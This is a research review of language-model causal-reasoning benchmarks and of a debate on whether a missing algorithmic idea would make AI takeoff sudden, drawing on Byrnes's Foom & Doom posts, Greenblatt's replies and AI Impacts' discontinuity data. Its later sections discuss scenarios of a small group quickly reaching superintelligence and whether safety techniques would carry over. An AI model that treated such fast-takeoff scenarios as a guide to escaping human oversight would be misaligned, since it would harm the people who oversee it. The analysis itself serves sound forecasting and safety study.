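A causal graph is a list of which variables directly affect which. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, wrote 1,200 yes-or-no questions that state a graph and then ask for a counterfactual. With invented names of the kind they use, one type of question looks like this:

> Kelp and Ziklo together cause Lumbo. Lumbo causes Wexi, Wexi causes Praf, Praf causes Tovo, and Tovo causes Yulm. We observed Ziklo. Would Yulm occur if Kelp had not?

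To solve the problem, we first infer from the observation that Ziklo occurred (abduction). We then set Kelp to "did not occur" and leave the other rules unchanged (action). Lumbo needs both Kelp and Ziklo, so neither Lumbo nor anything further down the chain occurs, and the answer is no (prediction).

This assumes that "together" means both are necessary. If either were enough, Ziklo alone would produce Lumbo and the answer would be yes. It also assumes that nothing outside the story can cause Yulm. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts CounterBench among benchmarks with ambiguous questions.

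The best-known test of this kind is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. Its yes-or-no questions are generated by a program and cover all three of Pearl's levels. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that early models such as LLaMa and the original GPT-3 did about as well as random guessing. The same group's Corr2Cause tests whether models can tell if a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), seventeen models, including GPT-4, were near chance on it. Extra training raised scores, but the gains did not carry over to questions of a slightly different kind. In the CaLM evaluation of May 2024, which tested 28 models on 126,334 samples, the models were weaker on interventions and counterfactuals than on association.

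Reasoning models have done better on these tests. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports scores of 89 to 92% for o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on 100 CLadder questions, and *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that reasoning models also have an advantage on Corr2Cause. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and tested a long series of OpenAI models on them. The right-hand column covers only "deterministic counterfactuals", which, like the Kelp question, involve no chance.

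| Model | All questions | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 71.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 91.7% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% |

The random forest in the last row is a simple statistical classifier that does no causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues trained it on superficial features of the questions, such as their length, the first two probabilities and the presence of words like "increase", yet it beat every model that answered without reasoning first. Many CLadder questions ask whether a treatment raises the chance of an outcome, and give that chance with and without the treatment. Comparing the two numbers usually gives the right answer, but it would give the wrong one in the drug example from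 Bareinboim and colleagues.

Clarke and colleagues then deleted information that a causal reasoner needs. When they removed the causal graph and the background conditions, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 61 to 71%. A little of that accuracy is legitimate, because one type of question has an answer that never depends on the numbers. A small change in wording could also affect GPT-5.2's answers. It always got one question right until the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working", after which it almost never did.

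CLadder has been public since 2023, so its questions have probably entered the training data of later models. New questions don't solve this problem, since a model can learn the patterns of the program that generates them. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the high scores most likely come from such patterns.

They are right that CLadder is a poor test, but their table suggests that the models do more than rely on superficial features. On deterministic counterfactuals, the random forest scored at chance, so the superficial features it used did not help. GPT-5.6 Sol got 93% of those questions right when it could reason first and 72% when it could not. The simpler explanation seems to be that it worked through the rules, though it may have learned a subtler pattern.

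Clarke and colleagues also found that frontier models scored about 50% on CounterBench, which they take as evidence that success on CLadder does not generalise. Those scores are hard to reconcile with other results. Dai and colleagues report 68% on the same benchmark for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and Chen and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score from 53% to 76% by making it write out the causal graph and reason in stages. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, which may have lowered the scores, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 52% even with its reasoning switched on.

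A model can score 50% without guessing. Half the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always gives the same answer also scores 50%, and Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini did this on four of the five question types. A model might do this because it consistently interprets the ambiguous wording in a way the question writers did not intend. High scores are not very informative either, since the random forest scored 79% on CounterBench after training on CLadder.

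Dai and colleagues tried to build a test with fewer faulty questions than CLadder. They checked 50 CLadder questions by hand and found that eight were ambiguous, lacked necessary information or had the wrong answer. If the whole benchmark has the same share of faulty questions, a perfect reasoner who had to guess on them would score about 92%, so the reasoning models may have scored as high as CLadder allows.

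Their own questions come from thousands of randomly generated graphs, and most require an exact number, so guessing rarely works. They also discarded many questions about interventions and counterfactuals that a solver could answer correctly by treating them as questions about a lower level. Such questions made up 58% of the set their program first produced and 38% of the set they kept. The table averages their results over the question types with numerical answers.

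| Model | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33% | 26% | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 25% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58% | 52% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B after causal training | 63% | 55% | 43% |

None of these is a frontier model, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. As in CaLM, scores fall from one level to the next. This is because counterfactuals take more steps. The causal hierarchy theorem does not explain the drop, since each question supplies everything needed to answer it. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, point out that when a question states the whole causal model, intervention can be easier than association. Fixing a variable at a value takes less arithmetic than reasoning backwards from an observation to its likely causes.

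Pearl's prediction about inoculations was partly right. Jin and colleagues found that swapping ordinary nouns for nonsense words made almost no difference on CLadder. But Qwen3-8B could often do a calculation in one form that it failed to recognise in another. It got 35% of the questions from Dai and colleagues right when they were written in symbols, 20% when they were written as stories, and 16% when they were written as computer code.

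Training on causal problems can substantially improve a model's scores without changing its architecture. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 67,000 such problems, with worked answers from larger open models, and its overall score rose from 25% to 53%. Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size, scored 35%. The trained model's average on seven causal benchmarks from other researchers also rose, from 60% to 69%, so it had learned more than the patterns of one question generator.

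Neither Clarke and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues report human scores, and most people would probably do badly at calculating exact counterfactual probabilities. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on easier judgements, in which two independent causes share an effect. Suppose rain and a sprinkler each occur half the time and either one wets the lawn. Seeing a wet lawn should raise the probability of rain from a half to two-thirds, and learning that the sprinkler was on should lower it back to a half. GPT-4o and Claude adjusted their estimates this way, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro did not. Both people and models wrongly treated the two causes as related, and Claude made this mistake least.

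### Finding causes by experiment

Psychologists study how people discover causes with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects are placed on it. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, built an online version and renamed the objects that activate it "nexioms" so that nobody could rely on knowing the original. The player chooses which combinations of four objects to test, then says which are nexioms and which rule the machine follows. The rule can be disjunctive, meaning any nexiom turns the machine on, or conjunctive, meaning all of them must be present.

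If objects 1 and 2 are the nexioms and the rule is disjunctive, object 1 turns the machine on by itself, and the player learns at once that it is a nexiom. If the rule is conjunctive instead, no object turns the machine on by itself, so the player has to test combinations. There are 16 possible sets of nexioms and two possible rules, which makes 32 hypotheses. Each test has only two outcomes, so it is guaranteed to eliminate at most half of the remaining hypotheses, and no strategy can guarantee the answer in fewer than five tests.

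The table shows how often players got both the objects and the rule right.

| Player | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek, chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

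GPT-5 solved 92% of the conjunctive problems and adults solved 67%. On the problems they solved, GPT-5 used about ten tests and adults about eleven. Samiei and colleagues stress that the models still lagged behind the top human players, but they defined those players as people who had made no mistakes, so no model could have beaten them. The gap between GPT-5 and ordinary adults is less certain than it looks, because GPT-5's 24 trials covered only six different problems, each repeated four times.

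*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets a problem closer to real research than one with four objects and a machine that never malfunctions. An agent sees a list of variables with random names and has to find which ones directly affect an outcome Y, and by how much. The data are noisy, and the agent has a fixed budget for collecting them, either through observations or through experiments in which it sets some variables and sees what happens to the others.

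The difficulty lies in the word "directly". Suppose that A affects B, and B affects Y:

B = 2A

Y = 3B

An agent that raises A by one unit will see Y rise by six and may report A as a direct cause. To learn that it is not, the agent has to change A while holding B fixed and see that Y stays the same. Liu and colleagues call this a controlled experiment.

The most closely studied model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model. It found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 problems when given the results of properly controlled experiments, but in only nine when the other variables had been free to change. In another test, it was shown the true causal graph and asked only for the size of each effect, and it ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts.

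Across 13 models, Liu and colleagues traced 94.5% of wrong answers to poor evidence and the rest to misreading good evidence. The 94.5% may be too high, because their method counts a variable as untested if the agent assessed it from observations alone. These problems have no hidden causes, so careful statistics on observations can also give the right answer. Even so, the models could draw causal conclusions about variables with meaningless names but often failed to collect the evidence they needed, which is close to the reverse of what Zečević and colleagues claimed.

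There is no human baseline, but Liu and colleagues tested a standard statistical procedure that screens the variables, runs one controlled experiment on each, and applies a significance test. With the same budget as the agents, it succeeded in 299 of 300 attempts. GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right causes every time on one set of fifteen problems.

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether agents could recover the whole causal graph. The score combined the share of an agent's claimed links that were real with the share of real links it found. The PC algorithm, with a simple rule for choosing experiments, scored 43%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 32% and GPT-5.4 at 23%. A randomly drawn graph scored 24%. The language models tended to claim too many links. Deb and colleagues present these results as a check on their benchmark, which they were still adjusting,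 so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

### Whether scores rise with compute

No study has varied training compute while keeping the data and methods fixed. The nearest substitute is a family of models of different sizes. Across all 18 of Dai and colleagues' question types, Qwen3-4B scored 24.2%, Qwen3-8B 25.1% and Qwen3-32B 34.9%. On CLadder, the same models scored 71%, 75% and 82%. If Alibaba trained them on similar amounts of text, training the largest took about eight times as much compute as training the smallest. Scores rose with size on both tests, but three models are too few to show the shape of the trend.

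Comparing OpenAI's models over time is harder, because later ones may have trained on CLadder. OpenAI trained the June 2023 version of GPT-4 before CLadder came out, so contamination cannot explain its 15-point lead over GPT-3.5. After that, scores without reasoning rose gradually, from 71% for GPT-4 to 76% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, 79% for GPT-5.4, 81% for GPT-5.5 and 84% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of this rise came from compute, better methods or exposure to the test.

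Inference compute has a larger effect. Letting GPT-5.2 reason before it answered cut its errors on CLadder by about two-thirds, from 23.7% to 8.3%. Without reasoning, errors fell by less than half from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the nexiom game, DeepSeek's reasoning model solved eight conjunctive problems and its chat model solved one, though the two share a base model. These results fit Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs that a transformer can solve far more problems when it writes out its working.

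These comparisons only test models with reasoning on or off, so they can't show whether accuracy rises smoothly as a model reasons for longer. Reasoning models have also been trained with reinforcement learning, so some of the gain comes from that training.

Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on causal calculations over graphs of ten variables, and found what looked like a threshold in model size. The 3-billion-parameter model tried to work through the problems at first but rarely succeeded, and training led it to answer immediately instead. The larger models improved at association and intervention, and made fewer mistakes such as confusing an intervention with an observation. On counterfactuals, where all the models started out weak, reinforcement learning did worse at every size than training them directly on the correct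 answers.

This supports Forethought's suspicion that reinforcement learning works only above a certain scale. A developer who applied the same training method to larger and larger models could therefore see no gain at first and then a large one. But the threshold depends on how often a model already succeeds, which researchers can measure before training. They can also lower the threshold, as Dai and colleagues did by giving small models worked examples.

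When models can run experiments, their size is a poor guide to how well they identify causes. On the harder problems from Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, found exactly the right causes 91% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older model from a more expensive line, did so 36% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 17% to 78% when its data budget was made 125 times larger, though it ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of the attempts with the larger budget. Giving it a few basic statistical tools, without increasing the budget, helped it more.

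Liu and colleagues compared six models on the same fifteen problems. Two ran about ten controlled experiments per problem, and the other four ran at most one. Their final scores varied more gradually, because a model can find the right causes without good evidence for them. The weakest model properly tested only 2% of the possible causes but still got 13% of the problems exactly right.

The other four models may not have needed more compute to do better. When Liu and colleagues added a five-step procedure to the prompt, three models that had never run a controlled experiment began to run between 2.7 and 4.5 per problem. They then solved 87%, 73% and 40% of the problems, still fewer than GPT-6 Astra solved without the procedure. If a few lines of instruction can produce this habit, developers could probably train it into a model, and it might then appear between one release and the next.

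## Whether a missing idea would make takeoff sudden

Suppose the critics are right that very capable AI needs an idea nobody has had yet. Recent tests make it doubtful that causal reasoning is the missing ability, but some other ability could be missing. Whether very capable AI would then arrive suddenly depends mostly on how much the first working version of the new idea can do, and on how quickly people can improve it.

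### A new idea when compute is plentiful

If a new method needs more compute than anyone has, its inventors must wait for bigger computers, and progress follows the growth of compute. If they already have far more compute than the method needs, they can run it at great scale immediately. This surplus is a hardware overhang. Such overhangs can also build up during a pause in training, but this one requires no pause and grows every year that the idea goes undiscovered.

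The transformer gives a sense of how much a delay matters. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that at the scale of 2017 it was worth 77 times as much compute as the older LSTM. Their two exponents imply that this advantage grows as compute to the power 0.388. If nobody had invented the transformer until training runs were 10,000 times larger, its advantage on arrival would have been

77 × 10,000^0.388 ≈ 2,740

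With physical compute growing 4.1× a year, a 2,740-fold gain equals 5.6 years of growth, compared with about three years for a 77-fold gain. The delay nearly doubles the jump, but the jump is still well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The calculation assumes that developers would have bought 10,000 times more compute to train LSTMs, which is doubtful if LSTMs had not earned them much money. Today's overhang also depends on funding for the current method, since language models attract the money that pays for the chips a successor could run on.

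### Explicit algorithms for causes and plans

In 2019, Rohin Shah sketched a kind of AI for which an overhang would matter a great deal. *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on AI safety, inspired the design, but Shah stressed that the book did not propose it. Explicit algorithms would do the causal reasoning and planning, and the system would represent its beliefs and plans in a form that people can inspect. Neural networks would supply only low-level inputs, much as vision does for human thought.

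Such a system would need algorithmic breakthroughs to handle combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each added step. For example, a plan made of 50 yes-or-no decisions has 2^50 versions, about a quadrillion. A planner that could split it into five stages of ten decisions, and settle each stage separately, would have to check only 5 × 2^10, or 5,120. On this problem, splitting the plan is equivalent to having about 220 billion times more compute, which is 16 years of growth at fivefold a year. The example exaggerates the gain, because real planners don't check every possibility and few real problems split so neatly. But it shows that the gain from a better algorithm could in principle exceed the ten-year threshold.

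Shah thought his imagined system would need very little compute to run, which made it "more compatible with a discontinuous takeoff", but he said takeoff could still be continuous if the algorithms improved gradually. He was not predicting that developers would build AI this way, and he could imagine learning alone producing powerful systems. A jump might be less dangerous with this design than with a neural network, because people could examine how the system chose its plans.

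### Byrnes's simple core of intelligence

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, makes the fullest recent case for a sudden takeoff. He expects a small group with a new method to produce superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He believes language models will never reach superintelligence, however far developers scale them. He does not defend that premise in the post, which is mostly about what would follow from it.

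Byrnes describes the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm repeated throughout, and notes that the brain's design has to fit in a small genome. He adds that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, science and computers, all with the same brain design. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have not found. He admits that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, but argues that simple ideas can take a long time to find. One of his examples is causal inference, which confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others produced an elegant framework for it.

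Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system of this kind, using a thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, ten of those chips could do it in about two months. OpenAI's whole stock of chips at the end of 2025 could perform that many operations in half a minute, so if he is right, the overhang is already enormous.

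Byrnes also expects the method to need very little further research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, to get from first looking relevant to AGI to reaching superintelligence. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human text, but the new method would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching human-level understanding that way would be hard, but Byrnes thinks anything that could block superintelligence would already have blocked the system before that point. Even without AI improving itself, he expects the whole interval to last two years or less, and can imagine a single training run covering all of it.

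A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Foom & Doom 1* doubts that a far better algorithm remains to be found. Several newer designs, including Mamba and a modern version of the LSTM, match the transformer but do not substantially outperform it. The commenter infers that these designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another commenter replies that the bottleneck could come from the whole approach, in which case a very different one might avoid it.

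### Whether weak versions would come first

The brain is good evidence that an efficient learning algorithm exists, but weaker evidence about how people would discover one. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that researchers will have a worse version of any new method before the full one. They may also combine it with language models, which would make it part of the existing trend. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developing such models took many years of research.

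Greenblatt thinks plentiful compute could even make takeoff more gradual. Suppose the first working version of a method needs 10^26 FLOP to reach human level, and the requirement falls tenfold every year. Somebody with only 10^22 FLOP could not build human-level AI for four years. A large laboratory could build it in the first year at great expense, giving everybody else three years' notice before it became cheap. Greenblatt similarly expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

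This requires a laboratory to spend heavily on a method that has not yet produced impressive results, though smaller test runs would cost much less. The warning might also be short, and outsiders would get none if the laboratory kept its expensive first system secret.

Byrnes answered that weak versions will exist but attract little notice. Language models already do so much that a rival method will look unimportant until it does something they cannot, and he thinks it will be almost finished by then. Another commenter objected that the brain might rely on 20 separate innovations. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation probably helped on its own. Researchers might find a few, build a crude or very expensive AGI, and need years to find the rest.

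Another reply was that people copying the brain need not find its parts in the order that evolution did. Someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place, even though engineers developed it through a series of cruder machines. The example shows how success could be sudden, but it depends on researchers copying a finished design that they do not understand.

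Board games provide evidence for both sudden and gradual takeoff. Greenblatt estimates from the training of AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught Go program, that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times more compute. If compute were scarce and grew fivefold a year, that would take between two and three and a half years. With a large compute overhang, a developer could make the jump at once. Progress in chess was much slower. Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, told the podcast host Filan in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* that chess programs started at roughly amateur level and took about 50 years to surpass people.

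Byrnes expects a new method that would be to language models what AlphaGo and its successors were to the older Go programs. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison suggests a different takeoff from the one Byrnes describes. Language models would first automate a substantial share of human work. The new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast amounts of compute rather than a small group's few graphics cards.

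AI researchers have already changed direction once in recent years. In 2019, a leading approach was reinforcement learning in games, as in DeepMind's MuZero. Language models then became the main route to more capable AI. Greenblatt says this change caused no large break in trends such as benchmark scores. Byrnes finds it baffling to call the change continuous, because the two kinds of system are so different from a safety perspective. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects the next shift to be much bigger than the one from recurrent networks to transformers, and to lead to systems whose safety properties resemble MuZero's more than those of language models.

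The two positions are compatible, since scores can rise smoothly even as the kind of system achieving them changes. Greenblatt accepts important differences but expects many safety techniques to transfer. If they don't transfer, a continuous takeoff would offer less protection than Shah hoped. The MuZero case is also weak evidence about capability. As Greenblatt says, MuZero's approach was not very useful for the tasks people cared about, so language models did not have to overtake it on those tasks.

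### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts looked for a more general answer in past technologies. It collected cases that people thought might have been sudden and measured the jumps in 38 trends. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of which were at least a century's. Many of the trends were too short or irregular to extrapolate with confidence, so the researchers also judged which jumps were clear departures from the earlier trend.

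Only ten events caused a clear jump of more than a century's progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of them. The last column of the table is a rough classification based on those descriptions.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend | Main source of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Size and effort |
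| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | Size and effort |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Existing technology crossed an ocean |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Existing technology crossed an ocean |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Unusual military demand |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Existing technology crossed an ocean |
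| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | New theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight | About 7,000 | New physics and heavy spending |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Existing technology crossed an ocean |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | New class of material |

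Only three of the ten cases depended mainly on a new scientific or theoretical idea. Grace leaves open whether insights cause more jumps than other kinds of progress, and ten cases are too few to settle it. But the list shows that new ideas can produce very large jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

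Nuclear weapons are also the closest of these cases to a hardware overhang. Grace notes that by the time people understood that such a weapon was possible, developing one was already worth a huge effort. The United States then spent $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project. Even so, her estimates, which are very uncertain, show no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, so a jump on one measure need not appear on a broader one.

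The first nonstop transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes were getting faster every year, but they couldn't break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly all the way. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships if it had had the range. By 1919, planes had improved so much that the first to cross nonstop was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

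A new AI method could follow the same pattern. It might improve for years on small problems while remaining useless for open-ended work, then cross some threshold where its accumulated improvements let it overtake language models. This is close to what Byrnes expects. But Grace points out that anyone who had watched rockets improve could have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles. Forecasters who follow only the records set by language models would be surprised by a new method, but they might see it coming if they also measured progress in less successful methods.

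These cases overstate how often jumps happen. AI Impacts (2019) says its sample is probably heavily skewed towards large ones, because its researchers were looking for them. A clear jump of more than a century appears in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, suggests a thorough investigation would find such jumps in about four of 50 technologies, or 8%. Even in the AI Impacts sample, each trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump per year, or 1% per decade. That average includes long periods when technology hardly changed, so it may be too low for a field as active as AI.

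Neither of the AI trends in the study contained a jump of even ten years. Chess ratings rose so smoothly that a program four years ahead of trend stands out. The other trend was in results from the ImageNet contest, where the convolutional network AlexNet did unusually well in 2012. AlexNet resembles the overhang story because its design was already old and computers had become far more powerful in the meantime. It was still only a few years ahead of trend, though the trend covered only two years of contest results.

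### The first reasoning models

The first reasoning models offer a more recent test. When OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, the record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose to 135.9, from 130.0 in June. It had been rising by about 3.3 points a year since GPT-4. Using AI Impacts' method, and counting the interval as a quarter of a year, the jump was

5.9 / 3.3 − 0.25 ≈ 1.5 years

The trend since GPT-4 covers only 15 months, which is a short baseline. Epoch AI's longer-run rate, before progress sped up in 2024, was about eight points a year. With that rate the jump shrinks to

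5.9 / 8 − 0.25 ≈ 0.5 years

The full version of o1 scored about 142 in December. If the preview and the full model are treated as one advance, the jump is about three years of progress at the slower rate, or one year at the faster rate. All four results are well short of ten years. Even at the slower rate, the preview would have needed to score about 164 in September to reach ten years. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 two years later.

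The lasting change was in the rate of progress. The record rose by about 31 points between September 2024 and September 2026, whereas it would have risen by 16 at the old rate of eight points a year. The extra 15 points equal nearly two years of progress at that rate, compared with half a year from the initial jump. Grace found a similar pattern in other technologies. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those, a change in speed coincided with a jump. But reasoning models shouldn't be credited with the whole acceleration in AI, since compute, data and other methods also kept improving.

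This case shows that a new training method can arrive when compute is plentiful, improve results quickly, and still produce only a modest jump in broad ability, but it doesn't rule out a larger jump. Reasoning models added a known technique to existing language models, so they started with nearly all of those models' abilities. Byrnes expects something to replace language models, and the replacement might stay far behind them for years and then pass them quickly. The jump in a single skill, such as mathematics, could also have been much larger than the jump in the combined index.

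### If no idea arrives

A missing idea may also stay undiscovered. Language models would then improve until they reached their limit, and takeoff would neither start suddenly nor continue gradually. People would still have useful AI and might take many years to find uses for it. Progress can stop for a long time after a burst. The Egyptians raised the record height for a building from 62.5 to 146.5 metres in about a century, and according to Grace nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

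One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Foom & Doom 1* saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years if language models fail. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm, if it has one. Another commenter replied that experiments on the scale of a human brain have only recently become affordable. A brain may perform something like 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. That much computation cost about $200,000 when the commenter wrote, and might cost $30,000 five years later. The second commenter did not think such considerations alone should put the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%. Byrnes expects a new method in "probably 5 to 25 years" but says nobody knows.

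A stall would make a later jump larger by AI Impacts' measure. The index gained about 12 points in the second half of 2024, which put it one year ahead of a trend of eight points a year. If the index had been rising by only one point a year, the same gain would have put it 11.5 years ahead of trend and counted as a discontinuity. Cheaper chips would also increase the overhang during a stall, even if investors lost interest. The longer the stall lasted, the less people would expect a jump.

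Safety researchers would at least have more time. Byrnes wants them to prepare for brain-like AI while it still looks irrelevant, because he thinks there will be almost no time once it looks important. He argues that they can already study brains, which gives them some idea of what such a system would be like.

AI systems might also end the stall by finding the missing idea. Byrnes doubts this, and expects language models to remain research tools like a search engine or a programming library. If he is wrong, growth in compute would matter again even though current methods had reached their limit, because laboratories could use the extra compute to run more artificial researchers and test more of their ideas.
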